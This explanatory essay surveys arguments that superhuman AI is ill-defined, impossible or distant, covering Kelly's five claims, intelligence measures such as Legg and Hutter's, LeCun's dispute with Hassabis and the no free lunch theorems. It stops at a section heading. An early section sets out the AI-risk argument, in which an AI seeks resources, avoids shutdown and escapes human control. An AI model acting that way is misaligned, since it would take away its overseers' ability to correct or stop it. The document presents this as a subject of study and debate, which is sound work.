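# Doubts that superhuman AI is possible or near: the arguments and the evidence

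## What exactly do the sceptics deny?

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many people who work on AI expect it within a few years, and some of them fear that it could drive humanity extinct or leave people with no say over their own future. Some of their critics reject the premise of this worry. They think that machines will never exceed human intelligence, or will not do so for a very long time, or that the term has no definite meaning.

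*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, a former colleague of Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form. Good wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined this, in a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), as a machine that would "far surpass" even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later writing on AI risk is about that condition.

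The definition in common use today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that far outstrips human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". The words "virtually all" exclude narrow AI, meaning systems that perform one task or a small range of tasks, however well. Machines have beaten people at particular tasks for decades without meeting this definition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives chess programs such as Deep Blue as the prime example of narrow AI. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess, but the paper notes that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

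Artificial general intelligence (AGI) sits between the two. It usually means an AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary widely. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of those tasks already. They define superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

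Someone who says AI will "pass us" soon, or never, could have either bar in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions. More testing does not always resolve such disagreements. When a research team reported in 2023 that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed on what the model had done but, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

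Researchers usually compare AI systems using benchmarks, fixed sets of scored tasks such as a few hundred science questions or a collection of software bugs to repair. A high score is good evidence that a system can do tasks of that sort, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

### The argument and its first premise

The case for treating superhuman AI as a danger comes in many versions, most of which resemble this one:

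1. AI will come to exceed human intelligence.
2. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it, so an AI of this kind could have goals that conflict with human interests.
3. Whatever its goals, it would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal.
4. People could not control or stop a system so much more capable than themselves.

The conclusion is that superhuman AI puts humanity's survival at risk.

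Authors divide this argument into premises differently. Müller and Cannon combine the arrival of superintelligence and the loss of control into one premise, the "singularity claim". They add what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The reasoning about resources and shutdown concerns what philosophers call instrumental goals, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes as useful "as a stepping stone" to something else. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), uses two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Participants in the public debate make the argument too. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks their statements into chains of steps, and twelve speakers there reason from AI becoming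 vastly more capable, through misaligned goals, to catastrophe.

Many critics accept the first premise and object later in the argument. Müller and Cannon, for example, accept both premises in their version of the argument but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim it means human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them, while in the orthogonality thesis it means only skill at achieving whatever goal a system has. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow, however capable machines become.

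Someone can also reject the first premise without doubting what machines could do. Cappelen and his co-authors describe a "cultural plateau", in which people ban AI research before AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. That is a prediction about politics, whereas the sceptics discussed here think that something about intelligence, or about the difficulty of the engineering, stands in the way of superhuman AI.

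### Unclear, impossible or distant

Sceptics make three different claims about superhuman AI, which people often confuse. Some say that "exceeds human intelligence" has no definite meaning. Others say that superhuman AI is impossible. Still others say that people will build it, but only after many decades.

Taken strictly, the three claims are incompatible. If the phrase "superhuman AI" has no meaning, then neither does "superhuman AI is a century away". And if nobody can ever build it, it has no arrival date. A careful critic can still use the claims as fallbacks ("and even if the idea did make sense..."), but then each one needs its own argument.

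Someone can find the idea unclear and still expect remarkable machines, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do. They argue that no single scale of general intelligence exists, because any way of weighting different abilities into one number would be arbitrary. Yet they expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and they warn that a silly mistake does not prove a system lacks "outstanding general intelligence". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, takes a similar position. It argues that a definition of AGI modelled on humans is not truly general, but the goal it proposes instead is still superhuman, as its title shows.

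For the opposite combination, a clear idea of something that nobody can build, mathematics supplies a neat case. AIXI is an idealised agent that achieves the best possible score on a formal measure of intelligence: average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. The definition is exact. But AIXI is incomputable, which means that no computer, however fast, can run it. A critic could take the same attitude to superhuman AI and say that we know well enough what it would be, and that scientific barriers will keep us from making it. (Genewein and colleagues, who treat AIXI as the theoretical ceiling, would disagree. They regard superintelligence as an approximation to that ceiling and think it unlikely that AI will level off near the human level.)

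The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) doubts only the timing and scale of AI's advance. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, he questions whether AI will soon automate its own development, rapidly become superintelligent and transform the world shortly afterwards. He expects slower improvement, more uneven abilities and a more gradual transformation. His position, which he calls responsible scepticism, does not assume that human abilities rest on some mysterious mechanism that machines could never reproduce. He concedes that none of his reasons is conclusive.

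A critic who holds one of these positions needs a further argument to conclude anything about danger, and that argument differs for each position.

Critics who find the idea of AI "smarter than humans" unclear must also show that the danger depends on the unclear part, which is not obvious. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a version of the risk argument that never ranks whole minds on a scale, so these critics still have to answer it. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, summarises its capability premise as the claim that people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. One can check performance on each of these tasks separately.

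To conclude that AI does not threaten humanity, someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible must also assume that less capable AI could not do the same damage. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that assumption. They imagine millions of AI systems of roughly human ability controlling weapons systems and large parts of the economy, and they borrow the word "supernumerosity" for the danger posed by such numbers. On their account, a technical barrier saves humanity only if it keeps AI too weak for catastrophic misuse as well, for instance by terrorists.

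The timeline objection combines the claim that superhuman AI is distant with the claim that its risks can therefore wait. How distant it must be for that to follow depends on the period under consideration. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive the next few thousand years, and over that span, doubts about whether today's language models will scale up don't matter much. A critic who cares mainly about the next ten years of policy may reasonably give the same doubts more weight.

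### Kelly's five claims

The best-known statement of the sceptical case is Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thought that fear of an AI takeover rested on five assumptions for which nobody had evidence. Against them he set five claims of his own:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so it is meaningless to call a machine "smarter than humans".
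2. The human mind is not general-purpose, and no AI will be either.
3. Cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another medium, such as silicon.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the factors in progress.

These claims are of different kinds. The first, the multidimensionality argument, is a complaint about meaning as Kelly words it in the list. Later in the essay he turns it into a prediction that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions, but no single AI will do everything better than we do. His claims about generality, cost and limits concern what anyone could build. His claim about progress concerns the power a superhuman AI would have if it existed. He argues that curing cancer takes experiments on living cells, and that these experiments run at their own speed however clever the experimenter is.

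Kelly's list has no separate item on how far off superhuman AI is, although he complains in the essay that he could find no evidence of AI performance growing exponentially. He still calls superhuman AI a remote possible threat, "worthy of considering", and compares it to an asteroid strike. He says people should support the foundation that works on asteroids, but should not plan cities around them.

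### AI in December 2026

Kelly's examples of machines that already outdid people were the pocket calculator and Google's memory for web pages. Machines have since become more capable. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the strongest public models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dated from 1859 and was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Williams, no enthusiast, suggests that the proof may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. The news unnerved many people in the AI industry,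 according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026).

AI models still fail at some tasks, sometimes in strange ways. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the benchmark trends with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds that the tasks AI can manage in those companies' messy work are far shorter than the trends suggest.

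For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), the Google DeepMind researchers Oran Kelly, Anastasios Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 prompts that people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answer at least 96% correctly on a single try. When they have to get a question and its close variants right every time, their average drops to 85.8%, and most of the wrong answers come from misreading a picture.

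## If intelligence has many dimensions, does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kevin Kelly's first claim is that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because there is no single scale of intelligence. On his blog, The Technium, he traces the idea of such a scale to an older mistake about evolution. People used to rank living things on a ladder, with fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals, and humans at the top. Kelly prefers a chart by the biologist David Hillis, a disk with the earliest organisms at the centre and every living species on the rim. Bacteria and cockroaches are on the rim with humans, and Kelly considers them all equally evolved after three billion years of unbroken reproduction.

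The analogy doesn't prove his point, because equally evolved species still differ in weight and speed and can be ranked on either. The same could also be true of intelligence, and the disk doesn't show otherwise.

Kelly's better evidence comes from animals. He names eight (parrot, dolphin, horse, squirrel, octopus, blue whale, cat and gorilla) and points out that nobody has a scientific basis for ranking them by intelligence. Zoologists have many measures, but each covers only particular kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which no person could do, but it has other abilities that are weak next to ours. The New Atlantis, in a sympathetic reading of Kelly, makes a similar point about whether a dog, a crow or a chimp is smarter. Each is suited to its own way of life, and those ways of life call for different abilities.

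Kelly sees the same pattern in machines. Calculators already beat people at arithmetic, but nobody calls them superhuman minds, because people do so many other things better. He expects future AIs to fit this pattern, with minds that are alien to ours rather than superior.

### The problem of weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the argument. Schwitzgebel first described it in a 2023 blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*, where he credited it to Chilson, then his PhD student. She wanted to discard the familiar scale that runs from subhuman through human-grade to superhuman. In their 2026 paper, they raise three objections to using "human level" as a mark on that scale.

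One problem with measuring machines against humans is that the standard changes as machines improve. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it, then decided that it required less intelligence than they had thought. Choosing humans as the standard is also arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling, and a standard based on human strengths leaves out what people can't do, such as detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

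The remaining complaint, vagueness, matters most for Kelly's claim. Suppose a researcher lists every type of cognitive task, gives each a weight, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into one score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this scheme Model X, and it might give the system an intelligence score of 3.56. But there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, whose weights give a very different score. A more sophisticated formula doesn't solve this problem. A researcher who adds a heavy penalty for incompetence at important tasks still has to decide how heavy to make it and which tasks are important.

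How much the many dimensions of intelligence undermine the phrase "smarter than humans" depends on how strongly abilities correlate. If they correlated perfectly, any reasonable weights would produce much the same ranking, and the choice between Model X and Model Y would hardly matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think abilities correlate poorly, at least across species, which is an empirical claim rather than a claim about what "smarter" means.

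They also concede that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". So at least some comparisons hold despite the disagreement over weights.

### Comparing minds ability by ability

To find out which comparisons survive, treat a mind as a list of scores, one for each ability. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Suppose that there are three abilities, each with a score from 0 to 10:

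| Mind | Scores | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| System A | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 5.4 |
| System B | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |

B beats the human on all three abilities, so B dominates the human. A wins on two and loses on the third, so neither A nor the human dominates the other. Saying which of them is more intelligent overall requires weighting the abilities, and the answer depends on the weights chosen. Equal weights put A ahead by 7 to 6, while a weight of 0.6 on the third ability puts the human ahead by 6 to 5.4. A is ahead whenever the third ability carries less than half the total weight.

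B's lead doesn't depend on how anyone chooses the weights, since every set gives B 7 and the human 6. In general, one mind dominates another exactly when it comes out ahead under every choice of positive weights. To average the scores, we have to assume that a point of chess skill is worth as much as a point of, say, tact, but to check for dominance we only need to rank the minds on each ability.

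This kind of ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked, is a partial ordering. The pairs it does rank are consistent, so if C dominates B and B dominates the human, then C dominates the human. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) uses the same relation to compare language models for a particular job, keeping only those that no other model dominates. A short proof shows that at least one always remains. The paper also warns that scores from different test conditions are not comparable at all. That warning applies equally to comparisons between people and machines.

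CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on Princeton University's technology policy blog, makes the point with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, and hit with both accuracy and power, which are separate skills. Yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than the post's author, because every one of them is far better at each skill. A commenter objected that people know the component skills of a centre fielder but may not understand those of intelligence as well. The objection is fair, because a machine that beats humans at every ability on a list could still be worse at abilities that whoever wrote the list left out.

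AI systems sometimes come close to this simple case when compared with each other. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several systems along eight dimensions. Their profiles have broadly the same shape. Their strongest abilities include language, social cognition and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), and their weakest include action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (the grasp that things still exist when out of sight). The systems differ mainly in overall level, with two Gemini 3 models at the top. When profiles differ mainly in level, the weights given to the dimensions make little difference to the ranking. AI and human profiles have different shapes, so comparing them is more like comparing A with the human.

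People who agreed on equal weights could still disagree about the ranking, because there is more than one way to combine scores. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI agents, describes a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the reverse scores. The ordinary average gives each of them 5. The paper uses the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a low score pulls the result down sharply. It gives each specialist 1.8, and someone who scored 2 at both would outrank them. By the same rule, system A scores 5.4 and falls behind the human, even though all three abilities count equally.

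Imas and colleagues' rule makes sense for a product that needs both code and documentation, because the worse of the two limits the product. A purpose can therefore justify one way of combining scores over another, but only for that purpose. An employer who needs only code, for example, should ignore the writing score.

"Smarter than humans" also doesn't specify which humans. B dominates the typical person in the example but not a specialist who scores (9, 2, 2). An AI that outdoes the average person can also do worse than a well-chosen team. In the model of Imas and colleagues, an equal mix of coders and writers has average skills of 5 and 5, which raises the team's competence to 5, nearly three times what any member manages alone. They therefore set a high bar for superintelligence, which they define without adding the dimensions together. The system must exceed every human at both tasks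 and at coordination, and it must coordinate so well that output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

### One number for every possible agent

Nineteen years earlier one of the three authors, Shane Legg, had proposed a single number. He and Marcus Hutter published the main attempt at a universal scale, *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns this into a weighted sum:

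Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game of chess or a game of guessing coin tosses.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
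- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets each environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with the kind of IQ-test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone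 says 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. Since 10 is the answer counted as correct, people already score higher on intelligence tests by preferring simplicity.

The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess carries little weight and the program does badly at everything else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher. AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, has the highest score by definition. How people would score is less clear. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and wondered whether people would score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

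Kelly allowed that somebody might one day discover a universal metric for intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure is a candidate, but nobody can calculate an agent's exact score because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter replied that they had offered a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which is a good definition even though no finite set of checks can confirm that a given sequence meets it. Their measure is likewise meaningful, though awkward to use. Legg and Veness later worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

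The choice of reference machine is a worse problem. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) explains that the machine is in effect a programming language. An environment with a short description in one language can have a long one in another, so changing the machine changes the weights and may change how agents rank. Legg and Hutter admitted this in 2007, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

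Hutter himself later helped to show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable agent, however stupid, some reference machine puts it as close as you like to the top score. They used a machine that gives almost all of the weight to one world. This world treats an agent normally as long as it acts exactly as the favoured agent would, and gives no reward after the first deviation, so it is wise to copy the favoured agent even if that agent does nothing. On another machine, AIXI itself scores near the bottom. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

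The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural. But they had no satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One could require that a standard machine be able to imitate the chosen one with a short program, but then one has to choose the standard machine. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the measure's dependence on the choice of machine may be a feature that reflects the existence of many kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess-like environments were the easiest to program would yield a measure of chess intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make nearly the same point as an objection.

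Other critics object to giving simpler environments more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the few at or below that level determine almost the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter showed that a single score for all agents can be defined with complete precision, but that score still depends on the choice of weights.

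### Which abilities count

One could drop the weights and call a machine smarter than humans if it did at least as well in every possible environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent meets this standard against any other across all computable environments. If one agent scores higher than another in some environment, the two must act differently in some situation. Some computable environment leads both agents to that situation and from then on rewards only the choice made by the agent that scored lower. That agent does better there, however badly it does elsewhere.

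So Kelly is right if "smarter than humans" means better at everything, but people who worry about superhuman AI don't mean that. Bostrom's definition covers only "virtually all domains of interest", which limits it to things people care about and allows some exceptions. This is a claim about many dimensions, and it doesn't require combining them into a single score. Bostrom does not always write so carefully. Kelly objects to a graph in his book that puts minds on a single line, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote passages that do require a single scale, because they describe a machine climbing from below the "human baseline" to parity and beyond.

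The definition doesn't specify how to count domains. Someone who splits mathematics into fifty domains and lumps all manual work into one could say an AI that is brilliant at proving theorems but has no hands exceeds people in virtually all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to count. If they are right, "superhuman AI" is a vague term with borderline cases, but some comparisons with people are still clear. A system that far outperformed people at everything on every reasonable list of domains would be superhuman, and a pocket calculator is not. Today's best models prove famous theorems but misread pictures of coffee mugs, so they look more like A than like B.

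The argument for an intelligence explosion does not need an overall measure of intelligence. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restates it with two specific capacities, G (he suggests programming ability) and H (some specific kind of reasoning). G must be self-amplifying, meaning that people can build systems with more G than they have, and each gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems with G. H must be a capacity people care about, and large enough increases in G must increase it. Chalmers argues that if these conditions hold, and no disaster or decision to stop intervenes, both G and H will go far beyond human levels.

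After Chalmers presented the idea in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that G was an "unspecified quantity" that Chalmers had connected to equally unspecified abilities. The published paper partly answers this complaint by defining the conditions formally and giving an example, but it does not prove that any real capacity meets them. Programming ability might stop amplifying itself after a few rounds, or it might grow without much improvement in other capacities. Chalmers finds it more plausible that science would keep pace than that happiness would, and he regards the extent of the correlations as an open question.

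### Kelly's claim as a prediction

Kelly does not consistently hold that the comparison is meaningless, since he also predicts on The Technium that "no one entity will do all we do better". A system that outperformed humans at everything they do would prove that prediction false, and it would be smarter than humans in a plain sense. His case against superhuman AI therefore rests on a prediction about what people will build.

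He supports it with a comparison to physical machines. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can go faster, lift more and cut better than any person, yet no single machine beats the average person at every physical task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar forecast for a different reason. They say people will probably keep some strengths, even against machines that are extremely good at a wide range of tasks, as long as the design of AI systems differs from that of the brain.

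Arithmetic makes the prediction seem plausible. Suppose human thinking consists of 20 abilities, and by some date an AI system has a 90% chance of surpassing people at each. If the 20 outcomes are independent, the chance that it surpasses them at all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. With 100 abilities, the chance is roughly 1 in 38,000. Someone can therefore be very optimistic about AI on every ability and still expect it to fall short on at least one.

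But the result depends on how many abilities a system must be better at, and Bostrom's definition requires only "virtually all". If 18 of the 20 are enough, the chance rises from 12% to about 68%. The chance could also rise over time. If the chance on each ability later reached 99%, the chance of all 20 would be about 82%. Anyone who predicts that no system will ever do everything better than humans has to explain why at least one ability will stay out of reach.

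The assumption of independence matters as much. If a system will surpass people either at all 20 abilities or at none, its chance of surpassing them at all 20 is 90%. Partial correlation gives a figure in between. Suppose there is an 80% chance of some general advance that gives a system a 99% chance on each ability, and that without it the chance on each is only 54%. The overall chance on each ability is still 90%, but the chance on all 20 is now about 65%.

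Trade-offs between abilities would instead lower the chance of surpassing people at everything. If improving at some abilities made a system worse at others, the chance could fall below 12%, or even to zero. Kelly believes that every mind faces such trade-offs, which is why he denies that any mind, human or artificial, can be general.

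## Is human intelligence general, and can any mind be?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, agrees with Kelly that the human mind is not general. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through many possible sequences of moves.

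Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he argued that human brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards both as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation a program can describe. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, let alone science and the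 Boeing 747.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He had disliked the word "general" for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a Paris talk from that February in which he called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason.

### Words and facts

Much of the dispute between Hassabis and LeCun is about what "general" means. Neither thinks a person can do everything well, and neither denies that people can learn an enormous range of skills, a range that Hassabis calls general and LeCun doesn't.

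But how much a brain can learn with its actual time and memory is an empirical question. LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis on this point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, published in February 2026. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but argue that it wouldn't matter if brains were, because real brains have limited memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

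Even for a small problem, a human brain could store only a tiny fraction of the possible rules. A grid of 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, can form 2^100 pictures, or about 10^30. A rule that sorts them into "yes" and "no" has to give an answer for every picture, so writing down an arbitrary rule takes 2^100 bits. The human brain has very roughly 10^14 connections between neurons, so it couldn't store most of these rules even if each connection held thousands of bits.

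LeCun is therefore right about the fraction. But nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so the fraction is a poor measure of how general people are in any useful sense.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't settle the question either, because a 1980s home computer is also an approximate Turing machine. His remark about inventing chess is a stronger argument. People play chess worse than computers do, but they wrote the programs that beat them. Someone who can build a tool to make up for a weakness can do far more than their unaided skills suggest.

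### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun's co-authors on the 2026 paper were Judah Goldfeder of Columbia University, Philippe Wyder of the company Distyl and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University. The four want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills rather than by how many it already has.

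Goldfeder and colleagues think that a good definition of AGI must describe something feasible, be consistent, and let people measure progress. They find that the popular definitions each fail at least one of these tests. They argue that Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible because no finite system can do well across all computable environments. Definitions based on a well-educated adult are inconsistent because they rest on human abilities being general, which those abilities aren't. OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", is hard to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

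Some of this is again a complaint about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is closest to one by the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. They object that Chollet calls this general and that he wants to benchmark it against people. Their definition is also vague, because it covers only tasks with "utility" and they leave open what counts as useful. Bostrom's "domains of interest" is vague in the same way.

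The definition of SAI is stricter than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in one respect. SAI must be able to surpass people at any human task, without exception, though it may need time to learn each one. Software can be copied, so the owner of one such system could train a thousand copies for a thousand different jobs. Together, the copies would outperform people at all of those jobs, even if no single copy did.

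LeCun expects machines to surpass us, though people who reject the idea of superhuman AI often treat him as an ally. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" to AGI because the former assumes nothing about what human intelligence is like.

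LeCun denies that language models will get there soon and that the result would be dangerous. He told the podcast that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate, and he told Manyika that people will still be the "boss" of AI systems that are better at research than they are. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to an October 2026 Fortune headline (Forlini, 2026). So he accepts the first premise of the risk argument and rejects the later ones, about conflicting goals and loss of control.

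### The no free lunch theorems

LeCun also gives a mathematical argument that no intelligence can be completely general. David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem about learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published related results about search and optimisation in 1997. Under these theorems, every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

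To see why, suppose a learner has studied some examples and must now answer yes or no to two items it hasn't seen. Assume that the four possible sets of right answers are equally likely, whatever the examples looked like. The table shows the number of right answers for each way of guessing.

| Guess | Truth: yes, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: no, no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
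| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every guess is right half the time on average, however the learner arrives at it, so a genius does no better than someone flipping a coin.

The same counting works for larger problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a case with sixteen unseen items, each with nineteen possible answers. About 288 quintillion rules fit the data already seen. For any one unseen item, each of the nineteen answers is predicted by the same number of rules, about 15 quintillion. If every rule is equally likely, the learner can infer nothing about that item from the data.

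The result depends on the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. If the examples so far were all "yes" and runs tend to continue, "yes, yes" might instead have a 70% chance and each of the other three outcomes 10%. Guessing "yes, yes" would then average 1.6 right, either mixed guess 1, and "no, no" 0.4, so a learner that expects runs to continue would beat one that doesn't.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the real world is like this second case. Data drawn uniformly at random from all possibilities would almost never have a short description, since at most 1 in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets can be compressed a great deal, so they can't be typical draws from all possible data.

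Goldblum and his co-authors also asked whether different subjects share similar structure. They took tables of data about things like airline delays, rearranged them as if they were images, and fed them to neural networks designed for vision. Nothing in the tables resembled a picture, but the networks learned them well enough for the team to prove limits on their error with new data. The language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences, and so did untrained language models. One learner that favours simple patterns can therefore do well at many subjects. It does badly on patternless problems, but no one could have solved those by learning.

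The theorem applies to people as well as machines. Averaged over all possible problems, a human learns no better than a lizard, yet people outdo lizards at nearly everything people care about. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine that outdoes people at those same things.

The theorem does support the more modest conclusion that every learner relies on assumptions about the world, and that a learner whose assumptions suit our world would fail in some others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that nobody can define "general learning" without choosing, openly or not, a distribution of tasks. That is a good reason to specify the tasks. But people and machines face the same world, and the theorem does not limit how much better one can be than the other in it.

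Goldfeder and colleagues also conclude that a system with finite energy to spread over infinitely many tasks would have none left for any one of them. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy, but it is a reasonable point. When memory and computing power are fixed, whatever goes to one task is unavailable for another. How much this limits a system depends on how much memory and computing power it has, and on whether the tasks have enough in common for learning one to help with the rest.

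### Hoel's superorganism

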